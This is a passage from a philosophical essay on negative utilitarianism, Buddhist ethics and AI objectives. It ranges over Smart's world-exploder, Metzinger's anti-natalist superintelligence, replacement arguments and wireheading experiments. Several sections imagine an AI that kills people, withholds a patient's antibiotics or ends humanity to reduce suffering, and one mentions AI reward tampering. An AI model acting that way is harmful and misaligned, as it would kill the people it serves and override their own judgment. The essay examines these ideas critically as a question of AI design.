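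The second premise is almost impossible to deny, since one future toothache makes it true. The argument doesn't strictly need the third, because most people will suffer more from future toothaches and illness than they would from a quick stabbing. Traditional Buddhists deny the fourth because they believe in rebirth. Anyone who doesn't believe in rebirth has to address the first premise.

Smart says that, by the same reasoning, painlessly killing even one man benefits him, and his friends should be glad his troubles are over. His family might lose his income, and people might panic if anyone could kill anyone, but a government could handle that by licensing killings.

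Popper had two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and blowing up the world would seem to violate both. Smart answers that tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the world ends. This is a weak answer, because people also object to tyranny when it makes nobody miserable. Smart adds that anyone who took the duty to minimize suffering seriously would let it override the other two principles, but that is true only of someone with no other ultimate aim.

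Popper probably did have others. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, points out that Popper was proposing practical principles for public policy, and that Smart named the view "negative utilitarianism". Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, also treated the urgency of relieving misery as a rule of thumb for policy, not a moral axiom. A health minister can safely follow such a rule because she is choosing between a hospice and a sports center and has no world-exploding weapon. But a developer who makes it an AI's whole objective turns the rule of thumb into an axiom, and the AI may have options that the minister never had.

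### A superintelligence that shares our values

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes an AI that reaches a similar conclusion without wanting to kill anyone. The AI is far better than people at science and moral reasoning, and it fully respects the values they gave it, including the wish to maximize happiness.

The AI studies living things and finds that they suffer much more than they realize. The good experiences in their lives almost never even balance the bad. It also finds that suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, so it isn't simply the reverse of happiness. Many people already think helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. The AI infers that people value minimizing suffering even more than happiness, though they hadn't noticed. Since nobody can suffer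 from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings.

Metzinger presents the scenario as a "cognitive tool" for thinking more carefully about the ethics of AI, not as a prediction, and he gives it no probability. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and Metzinger explains that its supporters generally want people to stop having children, not to kill those who already exist. The AI in his scenario only tries to make people's own moral intuitions consistent, and he doesn't assume that there are moral facts for it to discover.

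He expects most people would reject the AI's conclusion however good its arguments were, and go to war with it. He blames "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to keep existing, even when existing isn't in our interest. He connects this with *bhava-taṇhā*, the craving for existence that the Buddha named in his first sermon.

Existence bias is plausible, but it isn't enough to support the argument. If people would call their lives worth living no matter how bad those lives were, then their saying so is weak evidence that they are right, but the bias doesn't show that they are wrong. The Buddha also described a craving for non-existence, so a preference for an empty world could be biased too.

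The step from urgency to value is doubtful too. A homeowner will drop everything to put out a kitchen fire, but she didn't buy the house to prevent fires. And if nobody can suffer from not existing because there is nobody to suffer, nobody can benefit from it either. One could reply that a world with less suffering is better even if it is better for no one, but that comes close to assuming Smart's first premise.

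Metzinger accepts that his premise about how much creatures suffer might be false, and that AI might make it false for humans by changing how our minds work. He doubts that even a superintelligence could do the same for wild animals.

### Negative utilitarianism and Buddhism

Negative utilitarianism is the view that only reducing suffering counts or, in another version, only reducing frustrated preferences. In *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition* (2014), Bruno Contestabile argues that Buddhists share some of the main intuitions of negative utilitarians. He uses the term more broadly, to include views that merely give suffering extra weight, and he sees that extra weight in Buddhist compassion.

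Contestabile also discusses the more pessimistic negative welfare hypothesis, which Metzinger cites. It holds that happiness and suffering have both increased during evolution, but suffering has increased more, so the world's total welfare is negative and getting worse. Contestabile says this resembles the noble truths, which he reads as teaching that more desire brings more suffering. A creature with stronger emotions is more attached to life and suffers more from its passing. He suggests that happiness in general may be like heroin, which some people can handle but which does more harm than good overall.

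He admits that surveys count against this, since most people say they are satisfied with their lives. But surveys miss people who are dying or caught in a war, and nobody knows how to weigh one person's misery against another's contentment. The choice of weights can decide the result. If 90 people rate their lives at +5 and 10 people rate theirs at −5, the total is +400. If suffering counts ten times as much, the total falls to −50.

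Contestabile reports that most people in a 2022 study gave suffering more weight, and that applying their weights to the World Happiness Report makes its total negative. But a negative total wouldn't show that the 90 contented people would be better off not existing, because it would reflect how much weight the other ten receive.

The hypothesis is more plausible if animals count. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but disagreed about chickens raised for meat, which got 3 from one and −8 from the other. Many wild animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. An AI that counted all sentient beings, as Buddhists do, might therefore find a negative total, though its estimates would be very rough. But the scores for hens are a good reason to get them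 out of cages, which doesn't require ending life.

The preference version of negative utilitarianism sounds more Buddhist. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued that people who want to maximize satisfied preferences should minimize frustrated ones instead, and he claimed the Buddha as an ally. On his view, satisfying a preference is no better than never having had it. In *Negative Preference Utilitarianism*, Contestabile explains that this makes a perfect life of one year worth the same as one of a hundred years, and an almost perfect life worse than none. He thinks traditional Buddhists avoid this absurdity because they see the end of desire as nirvana, a perfect state, while negative utilitarians see non-existence as merely neutral.

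The gap that Doctor and colleagues call stress raises a similar problem because it is zero both for a liberated monk who wants nothing and for an empty field.

Contestabile shows that Buddhism resembles negative utilitarianism, but not that Buddhists are negative utilitarians. In *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, Baker reports that most scholars don't consider early Buddhist ethics utilitarian. On his reading, the early texts recommend compassion mainly because it is part of the path to one's own liberation, not because it produces the best total outcome. An AI that minimizes total suffering would have to add up the world's suffering, which someone following that path doesn't need to do.

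### What the designers put in

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor agrees with Metzinger that there are many reasons to think reducing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and that existence bias is a useful idea. But he doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. Its designers must first decide what they mean by ethics, and that decision could largely determine what the AI concludes.

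Suppose a woman of 70 has painful arthritis and says she is glad to be alive. One system infers her values from her behavior, such as taking her tablets and booking a holiday for next year, and it will never conclude that she is biased toward living. Another system estimates what a wiser and better-informed version of her would want, and it could reach that conclusion. But its designers would have to decide what counts as wiser, and whether to trust what she thinks when her hands hurt at 4 a.m. or what she thinks at lunch with her grandchildren.

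The designers could also rule out Metzinger's conclusion by telling the system never to treat the wish to go on living as a bias. Gloor sees a drawback to this, because people have often had moral blind spots and might want a system that could point them out. But if the system couldn't persuade them by honest argument, they would have to choose between trusting its design and their own judgment. Trusting their own judgment seems safer here, because extinction is permanent and people who wrongly go on having children can still stop later.

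Gloor would rather aim for a future with the broadest possible support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against disaster. The need for broad support probably rules out universal anti-natalism.

His reply works well against the idea that a superintelligence would discover that life should end. It doesn't help if someone has deliberately built a system to minimize suffering and nothing else, because the designers have then built in that conclusion themselves.

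### Life goals, happiness and replacement

The obvious fix is to have the system value something besides reducing suffering. Gloor objects that Metzinger considers only how people feel and leaves out their life goals. A rock climber may accept fear and aching muscles as part of what she wants to do. A man halfway through building a boat wants to finish it, and even a painless death would prevent that.

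Life goals therefore give the system a reason not to kill someone, provided it counts a goal as frustrated when the person who holds it dies. But a system that counted only frustrated goals would still prefer that nobody have children, because someone who is never born has no goals to frustrate.

A system that counts happiness also has a reason to want future people. Smart suggested that the ruler's act is wrong because many of the lives destroyed would have been happy. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety work that concentrates on avoiding harm, comparing this work to negative utilitarianism and arguing that it lacks a positive target.

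But Knutsson argues that theories that count happiness can also recommend killing everyone. Suppose each of the town's hundred people will have 10 units of happiness and 4 of suffering, and an AI could replace them with a hundred artificial beings who would each have 12 and 5:

| What the system does | Total suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the townspeople alone | 400 | 600 |
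| Kills them painlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Kills them painlessly and replaces them | 500 | 700 |

A system that minimizes suffering would kill the townspeople, and a system that maximizes the balance of happiness over suffering would kill and replace them. Knutsson notes that by 1984 philosophers were discussing replacement, but that they have barely mentioned it since, while continuing to repeat the argument against negative utilitarianism.

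Knutsson finds replacement the more objectionable of the two. People often accept killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured horse or a police officer shoots a gunman, but creating extra happiness doesn't seem to him a good enough reason to kill. The distinction is fair, but the townspeople aren't dying in agony like the horse or threatening anyone like the gunman. Knutsson also denies that positive well-being exists. He says that even at the high points of his life he has mainly felt relief. Many people would describe their own high points differently, and he isn't sure what more anyone can say to settle the matter.

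Knutsson also considers whether killing everyone would ever have the best results in practice. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, and no humans left to help them. Sentient life might evolve again. An AI that wiped out humanity might spread through space and create many more beings that suffer, though humans might do the same if they survived. A system that refrained from killing only for reasons like these might decide to kill if its estimates changed.

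Some utilitarians recommend following ordinary moral rules because this usually has better results than calculating each time. Knutsson replies that, on their theory, killing everyone would still be right if it had the best results. And they might recommend calculating when the stakes are this high.

If Knutsson is right, negative utilitarianism isn't unusually dangerous, but that offers little reassurance to someone choosing an AI's objective. If the objective also counts happiness, the AI has a reason to keep *someone* alive, though not the people who are alive now.

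### Going extinct and being extinct

Smart's ruler kills people, while Metzinger's AI would have them stop having children. Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, offers a way to compare these cases by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres sorts views about the state into three groups:

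- *Equivalence views.* There is nothing bad about being extinct, so extinction is only as bad as the way it happens.
- *Further-loss views.* Being extinct is also bad because of what the world would lose, such as future happiness, art and science.
- *Pro-extinctionist views.* Being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Torres, who leans toward an equivalence view, imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. If the superintelligence used good arguments and no coercion, someone with an equivalence view would presumably have no objection. Someone with a further-loss view would still consider the extinction a tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would welcome it.

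But most pro-extinctionists would condemn a superintelligence that killed people. David Benatar, a philosopher who defends anti-natalism, accepts what he calls a "dying-extinction" and rejects a "killing-extinction". Not all pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be good. Torres quotes Knutsson as calling it the best possible world but declining to call it good.

An AI that only minimized suffering would have no reason to share Benatar's objection to killing. If humanity took 120 years to die out, people would go on having toothaches and losing their friends throughout that time, and a painless weapon would prevent all of it. Metzinger's AI is gentle because it also respects the interests of people who are already alive. Without that value, it would have reason to use such a weapon, as in Smart's scenario.

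Human extinction could cause a great deal of suffering. Torres argues that people who knew humanity was ending might feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. Benatar thinks the last generation could be so miserable that it might be justifiable to phase in extinction by creating some new people. But a system that counted only suffering could avoid the despair by killing everyone without warning.

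### Smaller decisions

A system might have a reason to end life without being able to do it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an AI obsessed with a single goal would be astronomically unlikely to exterminate humanity, because it would have to list every possible obstacle and find the best way to remove each one, which no computer could do. But the AI would only need a plan that worked, not the best possible one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game.

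Knutsson gives more practical reasons for doubt. He thinks a nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that killing everyone with germs would be extremely difficult. But he considers AI one of the more feasible causes of human extinction.

An AI that minimizes suffering could do harm long before it could threaten everyone. Suppose a hospital lets it decide which patients to treat, and a man of 68 comes in with pneumonia. Antibiotics would probably give him another fifteen years, which would include some back trouble, the death of his brother and a final illness. He would avoid all three if he died tonight under sedation, so the system has a reason to withhold the antibiotics. His family's grief would count against letting him die, so that reason would be strongest for patients with no one to grieve for them.

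## Do Buddhist teachings answer the extinction argument?

Buddhists have several good reasons not to want an empty world, but few of those reasons would restrain an AI whose only objective was to reduce suffering. Some depend on rebirth, and the rest rely on something other than reducing suffering, such as a rule against killing or a good that an empty world would lack.

Philosophers who raise the problem for Buddhism usually put it in terms of suicide. None of them recommends suicide. They assume that a theory recommending it would be wrong, so they treat the problem as an objection. If the question is personal, a doctor, a crisis line or a trusted person can help.

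### Westerhoff's objection

The philosopher Jan Westerhoff argues in *Buddhism without Reincarnation* (2017) that naturalized Buddhists have the most trouble with the extinction argument. The central goal of Buddhism, he says, is to end suffering completely and permanently. If the mind depends on the body and stops when the body dies, death achieves that goal without the long training in ethics, meditation and wisdom. Practice would only reduce a naturalized Buddhist's suffering, while death would end it, and Westerhoff finds it hard to see why she should prefer practice. Since he assumes that she should, he concludes that Buddhism needs rebirth.

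Amod Lele, a Buddhist philosopher who doesn't believe in rebirth, discusses this argument in his Indian Philosophy Blog post *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth*. One could object that a suicide causes great suffering to other people, but Lele answers that this only makes the conclusion worse. If the aim is to end everyone's suffering, the long-term ideal would be the extinction of all life, which would leave no survivors to grieve. This is the same conclusion as in Smart's world-exploder case, and Lele finds it as unacceptable as Smart did.

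The objection is older than naturalized Buddhism. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue from around 100 BCE excerpted online by The Ethics of Suicide, an Indo-Greek king asks the monk Nāgasena why the Buddha forbade suicide while urging his followers to put an end to birth, old age, disease and death. Nāgasena answers that the Buddha wanted people to end the whole series of rebirths, which suicide doesn't do. He adds that the Buddha wanted to protect good people for the sake of others, because a good person is like a medicine to them, or a boat across a flood.

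The second answer doesn't depend on rebirth, and even an AI that only minimized suffering would accept it up to a point. It would have a reason to keep a nurse alive as long as she relieved more suffering than she experienced, but her patients would be less safe. If everyone died at once, nobody would be left to need the medicine or the boat, so the answer doesn't protect against extinction.

### Does death end dukkha?

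Traditional Buddhists deny Smart's premise that nobody suffers after death. If the dead are reborn elsewhere, killing everyone in this world would do very little to reduce suffering. This is the only Buddhist reply that works even if reducing suffering is the sole goal. An AI that was certain of rebirth would see that killing everyone was futile, even without a rule or a further value.

But even then, some people would be at risk, because if good people go to heaven, they might seem better off dead. In the *Pāyāsi Sutta*, an early discourse, the skeptical chieftain Pāyāsi argues that virtuous people would hurry to die if they knew that something better awaited them. The monk Kassapa answers that good people don't force what is unripe to ripen, and that their lives benefit gods and humans, which is a reason to stay alive that doesn't depend on how much they suffer.

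Liberated people still feel bodily pain, but they will not be reborn, so death ends all their pain. An AI that believed in rebirth and counted bodily pain as dukkha would therefore have a reason to kill the people Buddhists most admire. Their usefulness as teachers would be a reason to spare them, but the AI would have to weigh it against their bodily pain.

The larger difficulty is that rebirth is probably false. Westerhoff urges Buddhists to look for theories in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind that could accommodate it. Lele compares this to creation science, whose supporters have had to explain away more and more contrary evidence. The best evidence Lele knows of comes from Ian Stevenson, who called the cases he collected only "suggestive of reincarnation". Even if those cases were genuine, they wouldn't show that a person's conduct affects her next life.

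Lele goes further in *A Buddhist argument against rebirth* (Indian Philosophy Blog), suggesting that belief in an afterlife is itself a form of clinging to the self. People can't bear the thought that they will stop existing, so they imagine that they won't. This might explain belief in heaven, but it fits rebirth less well, since Buddhists have traditionally regarded rebirth as something to escape. Lele's stronger argument is that drugs and brain injuries change the mind in ways neuroscientists increasingly understand, which suggests that the mind stops when the brain does.

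An AI that reasoned from the same evidence would probably give rebirth a low probability. Suppose it settled on 1% and assumed that anyone reborn would suffer as much as if they had never died. Painlessly killing everyone would still remove 99% of the suffering it expected. Developers could train it to be certain of rebirth, but then everyone's safety would depend on the AI keeping that one belief.

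### The craving for non-existence

In his first sermon, the Buddha listed craving for non-existence among the causes of dukkha. In *The Water-Snake Simile*, he complains that other teachers falsely accuse him of teaching the annihilation of an existing being, when he teaches only suffering and its end.

The monk Yamaka makes the same mistake in another discourse, *To Yamaka*, when he concludes that a liberated monk is annihilated at death. His companions consider this an evil view and ask Sāriputta to correct him. Sāriputta asks whether Yamaka can identify the liberated person with the body, feelings or any of the other aggregates, or find him apart from them. Yamaka can't, even while the person is alive, so he has no basis for saying that death destroys that person. He can say only that what was impermanent and painful has ended.

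These discourses show that Buddhists don't think of liberation as a wish for nothingness. They are less useful for arguing against someone who wants to end life. A translator's note to *The Water-Snake Simile* explains that people mistake nirvana for the annihilation of a self. On the Buddha's view, there was never a self to annihilate, only a process, which nirvana ends. But an AI that had killed someone could likewise say that there was no self to destroy and that it had ended a painful process.

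A traditional Buddhist can reject this defense because killing someone doesn't end the process, which continues in the next life. Without rebirth, killing someone is harder to distinguish from ending the process. The philosopher Evan Thompson points out in a comment on Lele's essay that materialists think everyone gets at death the release that Buddhists traditionally work toward over many lives. Yamaka expected annihilation only for the liberated, as a note in Dhamma.gift's edition explains, but a naturalized Buddhist expects it for everyone.

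The teaching about craving for non-existence holds up better without rebirth. A person who longs not to exist suffers from the longing, and a good teacher would help her let go of it. That is sound advice about people, but it wouldn't restrain an AI. Smart's ruler could use his weapon without longing for anything, and his victims might all want to go on living. A system that prefers a total of 0 to a total of 400 doesn't obviously crave non-existence either. If it did, its craving would add only a little to the total and would presumably end soon after everyone else had died.

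### Removing craving without removing life

The most natural Buddhist reply is that the noble truths call for removing craving, but killing people removes the people instead.

An AI that minimized craving instead of distress would still give an empty town a score of 0. If there is no rebirth, that score would be correct, because no one would be left to crave anything. Similarly, paving over a garden does get rid of the weeds. The owner can still object, because she wanted a garden and getting rid of the weeds was only part of that.

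A developer could specify that craving must end in a living person, through that person's own understanding. This would follow the Buddha's instructions, which prescribe a path as well as a result. But Westerhoff asked why the path should matter if only the result counts. Anyone who requires a living person no longer treats reducing craving as the only aim. They must also believe either that it is good for someone to be there to be free, or that some ways of ending craving are impermissible.

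### The deaths at Vesālī

In the early Buddhist story *At Vesālī*, monks wrongly try to get rid of their own bodies. The Buddha praises a meditation on the body's unattractiveness, then goes into seclusion for two weeks. The monks practice it until they are so disgusted with their bodies that they seek death, and as many as thirty die in one day. When the Buddha returns and asks why there are so few monks, his attendant Ānanda explains and asks for a different method. The Buddha then teaches the survivors to meditate calmly on their breathing.

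The version in dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka*, an online edition of the monastic rules, adds a killer called Migalaṇḍika. Some monks ask him to kill them and offer him their robes and bowls. He is horrified after killing them, but a god from the realm of the Lord of Death congratulates him on "helping across those who hadn't yet crossed". Encouraged, Migalaṇḍika goes from dwelling to dwelling asking whom else he can help across, which terrifies the monks who still have attachments.

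The god reasons much like the benevolent world-exploder, and the storytellers plainly thought this reasoning was evil. In the Chinese version that Anālayo translates in *The Mass Suicide of Monks in Discourse and Vinaya Literature* (2014), the god serves Māra, the tempter.

Anālayo, a scholar and monk, compares two versions of the discourse with six versions from the monastic rules. They agree on the main events but not on the number of deaths, which is sixty in some, up to sixty a day in others, and five hundred in a later commentary. He thinks teachers made the story more dramatic because they used it to train new monks. Some other Indian ascetics approved of ending one's own life in certain circumstances, and the story taught monks that Buddhists were different. It is therefore better evidence of what early Buddhists believed than of what happened at Vesālī. Anālayo also quotes another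 scholar, Tse-fu Kuan, who sums up the lesson by saying that the practice was meant to remove "desire for the body, not the body itself".

The monks' mistake resembles the one people fear from an AI. The Buddha had recommended the meditation only in general terms, and they pursued it without the balance that fuller instructions would have given them. He then gave them a better practice, but he also made a rule.

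### The rule against killing

Under the rule, the community permanently expels any monk who intentionally kills a human being or looks for the means to do so. The Buddha soon extended it to any monk who praises death to someone or encourages them to die. He did this after some monks fell in love with a sick man's wife and so told the man that he had lived well, would go to heaven and was better off dead. The man believed them, stopped looking after himself and died. In I. B. Horner's translation, *Vinaya Pitaka (1)* (2014), the forbidden words include "what use to you is this wretched, difficult life?"

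Those monks had a selfish motive, but the rule also covers killing out of kindness. In another case in the monastic rules, monks praise death to a sick companion out of compassion, and he dies. The Buddha tells them that they have committed an offense requiring expulsion. He gives the same verdict on a monk whose request led an executioner to kill a condemned man quickly instead of torturing him.

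These verdicts are hard to explain if the rule is meant to minimize suffering in each case. It arguably minimizes suffering in the long run, because people who kill out of compassion often deceive themselves, as Migalaṇḍika did. That is a good reason for humans to have the rule, but an AI that accepted it only for that reason would abandon it once it was confident that it wasn't deceiving itself.

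The rule against killing doesn't depend on belief in rebirth. Traditional Buddhists believe that killers suffer for it in later lives. Naturalized Buddhists lose that deterrent, but they can still think killing is wrong, as do most people who have never heard of karma. For an AI, the rule would have to be built in as a limit on how it may reduce suffering. It would then forbid the ruler's weapon, however painless, and would also forbid a chatbot to tell a sick man that he would be better off dead, even if hearing it lowered his distress rating.

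Applying the rule to a machine would take some work, because the Buddha's verdicts depend on intention. If monks massage or bathe a sick companion and he dies, they have done nothing wrong unless they intended his death. The Buddha repeatedly asks monks what they were thinking, but it is harder to establish what an AI intended when it recommended a strong sedative. Someone might also argue that the hospital system didn't kill anyone by withholding antibiotics.

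Another gap in the rule is that it protects only human beings. A monk who kills an animal has to confess but may stay in the community, so under a literal reading of the monastic code, an AI could exterminate the world's wildlife and remain in good standing by confessing. The rule also doesn't cover an AI that persuades people to have no more children, as in Metzinger's scenario, because such an AI doesn't aim at anyone's death.

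The Buddha could extend the rule after the sick man died because there was still a community to follow it. Anālayo observes that in the monastic texts the Buddha often fails to foresee a complication and has to revise his ruling. This embarrassed later commentators, some of whom believed that he knew everything. Revising rules after something goes wrong is sensible for monks, who can do only limited damage before a rule is changed. If an AI could kill everyone, the first mistake might leave nobody to revise the rule.

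### Killing out of compassion

Some Mahāyāna texts allow exceptions to the rule against killing. In the *Skill in Means Sutra*, the Buddha describes an earlier life as the captain of a ship carrying five hundred merchants. He learns that a robber on board plans to murder them all. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the robber in anger and suffer for it in hell. If he does nothing, the merchants will die and the robber will go to hell for far longer. So the captain kills the robber himself, expecting to go to hell in their place. Asaṅga likewise allows a bodhisattva to kill a bandit who is about to commit mass murder, and Śāntideva writes more generally that a compassionate person may do what is forbidden when it will benefit others.

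Buddhists have not always forbidden killing absolutely, but these cases differ greatly from the extinction argument. The captain kills to stop an imminent murder, after considering the alternatives, and not to spare anyone the ordinary troubles of life. He also acts partly for the robber's own good, which makes sense only if the robber would otherwise be reborn in hell. Without rebirth, the story is about defending other people, which most ethical theories permit.

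Someone who killed people to free them from their own suffering would be more like the saṃsāramocakas ("liberators from saṃsāra"), a group that classical Indian authors describe as killing living beings for that purpose. Lele notes that we know of them only through their opponents, and they may never have existed. Those opponents seem to have thought that describing the group's beliefs was enough to discredit it.

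The exceptions are more worrying when an AI applies them than when a human reader does, because the reader can see that a murderous robber differs from a man of 68 with pneumonia. An AI that only adds up suffering would see two deaths that each prevent some. If its designers allowed it to kill whenever compassion required it, and let it decide when that was, the rule would no longer protect anyone whose death it calculated would reduce suffering. The captain also had to accept terrible consequences for himself, which would make most people think hard about whether the killing was necessary. An AI would have no similar reason to hesitate unless someone gave it one.

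### More to life than ending suffering

Lele's own answer to Westerhoff, in *Beyond the removal of suffering* (Indian Philosophy Blog), is that a Buddhist can prefer a life with less suffering to no life at all because there is more to life than removing suffering. Lele agrees with Śāntideva that nobody disputes that suffering should be prevented, but says many people dispute that preventing it should take priority over everything else. Someone can accept that all of life is impermanent and unsatisfactory and still think some of it is worth having.

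When Lele first heard about Indian renouncers, at the age of six, Lele said that if you free yourself from sorrow, you also free yourself from joy. Lele later chose marriage and family life over a monastery, although the early texts and Śāntideva treat that choice as second best.

Westerhoff's rejoinder is that a view like this may no longer be Buddhism. In *Clarifying Why I Am Not a Buddhist* (2020), Thompson describes such views as treating awakening as a psychological state of well-being, and the path as a way to flourish as well as to suffer less. Lele replies that Westerhoff would need to argue for excluding such views, and that Buddhists have rarely lived as though ending suffering were their only aim. Scenes from the *Rāmāyaṇa*, a Hindu epic, cover the walls of Thailand's most sacred Buddhist temple, and it would be odd to say they are there only to reduce dukkha.

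The concession matters more to someone designing an AI than who is right about the name. Lele thinks that a Buddhist who gives up rebirth *must* accept goals besides reducing dukkha, because the alternative is to approve of killing. Westerhoff thinks that a Buddhist who has no other goal must keep rebirth. They disagree about whether to keep rebirth or accept other goals, but they agree that ending suffering can't be the only goal of someone who believes that death is the end.

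Śāntideva couldn't accept Lele's answer. In a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, Lele explains that Śāntideva values wealth, status and a comfortable life only as they help people toward virtue and liberation. Śāntideva could instead say that a bodhisattva's life is so joyful that it is better than extinction, since he claims that an advanced bodhisattva can be happy even under torture. But Lele admits that other passages describe bodhisattvas as pained by compassion, or as having no emotions at all. This argument also doesn't show that life is better than extinction for the vast majority of people, who aren't bodhisattvas.

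### Is liberation good, or only neutral?

Baker, who raised the samsaric futility problem, distinguishes two ways a Buddhist could be pessimistic about unawakened life. *Weak pessimism* is the view that the world contains more bad than good, though there are real goods and the balance could change. *Strong pessimism* is the view that there are no goods at all. On this view, dukkha is bad and its absence is merely neutral, so awakening takes a person from a bad state to a neutral one.

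Strong pessimism without rebirth leads to the extinction argument. Baker accepts that an altruist who held this view would have a reason to stay alive and help others. But the altruist would also have to agree that the best act would be to destroy all sentient life, which Baker considers a decisive reason to reject the view. He can't rule out that some Buddhists held it, but he thinks weak pessimism fits the tradition better.

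As evidence, Baker notes that the Buddha denied that a liberated person's final nirvana is non-existence, and that an early discourse calls nirvana "the greatest bliss". He also cites Śāntideva, who asks what the point of a liberation without sweetness would be, and wishes that all beings may live happily forever and that the very word "death" may perish. Baker then asks readers to think of the best experience they have ever had. It is hard to believe that the experience would have been better off not happening merely because it contained a trace of dukkha.

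The last argument is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how one reads a few lines of scripture. A strong pessimist would have to say that a child's delight in snow is just relief, which is much harder to believe than that "bliss" is just a poetic name for relief. *To Yamaka* offers some support for that reading of "bliss", since it gives little sense that anyone is left to enjoy anything.

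Baker finds it plausible that Buddhists value the conscious experience of being free from dukkha. If so, a world of awakened people would be good, and an empty world would be neither good nor bad. This reply doesn't depend on rebirth, and it explains why someone should practice for thirty years instead of waiting for death. But it adds a positive good to the goal of reducing suffering. An AI given only the original goal would have no reason to care whether anyone was there to enjoy the result.

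### A good that still needs a rule

Even with that good added, an AI might have a reason to kill. Under weak pessimism, the world may be worse than nothing at present, and an AI focused on the near term could end it before it improved. Suppose 20 of the town's hundred people will eventually be liberated and have lives worth 10 each, while the other 80 will have lives that are slightly bad on balance, at −1 each. The town's total is 200 minus 80, or 120, which is better than the 0 of an empty town. But if the AI painlessly killed the 80, the total would rise to 200.

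If ordinary lives are slightly good instead, at +1 each, the total is 280 and killing the 80 would lower it to 200. Whether the AI would kill most of the town therefore depends on a judgment about ordinary happiness that philosophers have argued over for centuries. Baker would say that ordinary lives can be worth living. A rule against killing would protect the 80 whether or not the AI agreed with him.

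Neither addition clearly rules out a gentle extinction in which people stop having children. An AI that aimed to maximize liberation would oppose it, since more people could be liberated if more were born. But Baker doubts that Buddhists would share that aim. They start from the problem of dukkha and look for a way out, and he thinks creating new beings so that they can overcome suffering would seem alien to them. They would want to help whoever already exists. A Buddhist who agreed with him might see nothing wrong with a village growing old and childless, as long as nobody had pushed the villagers into it and someone was still there to teach them.

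## Would engineered bliss end dukkha?

An AI that wasn't allowed to kill anyone might still try to end suffering by making everyone feel wonderful all the time. This would probably fail with today's brain stimulation, which can strengthen craving without giving much pleasure. A better technology might one day produce lasting bliss without craving. Buddhists could object to that too, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with suffering.

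Wireheading means producing a pleasant feeling directly, without its usual cause. The word comes from the wires that scientists put into rats' brains. AI researchers also use it for a system that tampers with its own reward.

### The rat and the pedal

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by chance while giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain. The rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for these shocks with no other reward.

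*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes how hard rats worked to stimulate their own brains. With an electrode in the best places, a rat stepped on a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and put up with far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would accept for food. The effect depended on where the electrode was, though. With one in the front of its brain, a rat pressed about 1,000 times in total, whether it had an hour or a whole day.

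*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that rats given current for up to six weeks lost weight at first and then regained it. The researchers took this to refute the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat, as it does in a popular version of the story where the rats starve to death beside their food. But these rats got the current whatever they did, so they never had to choose between it and a meal. Animals that have to work for the current can be very stubborn. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* relays an unpublished story about macaques that wouldn't let go of the control when a session ended, a problem that a mechanic at the air force base solved with a motor made for retracting an airplane's landing gear.

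Many psychologists in the 1950s thought a reward was only relief from a drive such as hunger. Olds argued that his rats were evidence against this, since they worked to increase stimulation rather than reduce it. Even if he was right, the result doesn't refute the strong pessimists, who think that pleasure is only relief from suffering, because a rat that presses a pedal 7,000 times for a shock may not enjoy it.

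### The woman with the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The current gave her erotic sensations, and she controlled its strength with a dial. As quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she used the device all day and stopped washing and looking after her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get more current. Over two years she had attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

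At times the patient begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. She seems to have wanted to stop but been unable to bear stopping. A system that measured bliss by how often people used the device would have rated her as extremely happy.

She is a single case, and other patients have done much better. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people who had electrodes implanted for that condition. Seven had felt unusually elated for about two days after a change in stimulation settings. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found the elation somewhat excessive. Only one mentioned a craving, for alcohol, and it soon passed.

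### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that wanting and liking arise from partly separate processes in the brain. Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and rats react in much the same way, so he uses these expressions to judge whether they like a taste. In 1991 he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated one of the classic "pleasure" sites in rats' brains. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their faces showed no more liking for sweetness and, if anything, more disgust.

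Liking can also occur without wanting. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the brain regions most important for reward. They never ate or drank voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when someone put sugar water in their mouths. Dopamine seems to drive wanting but have little effect on liking.

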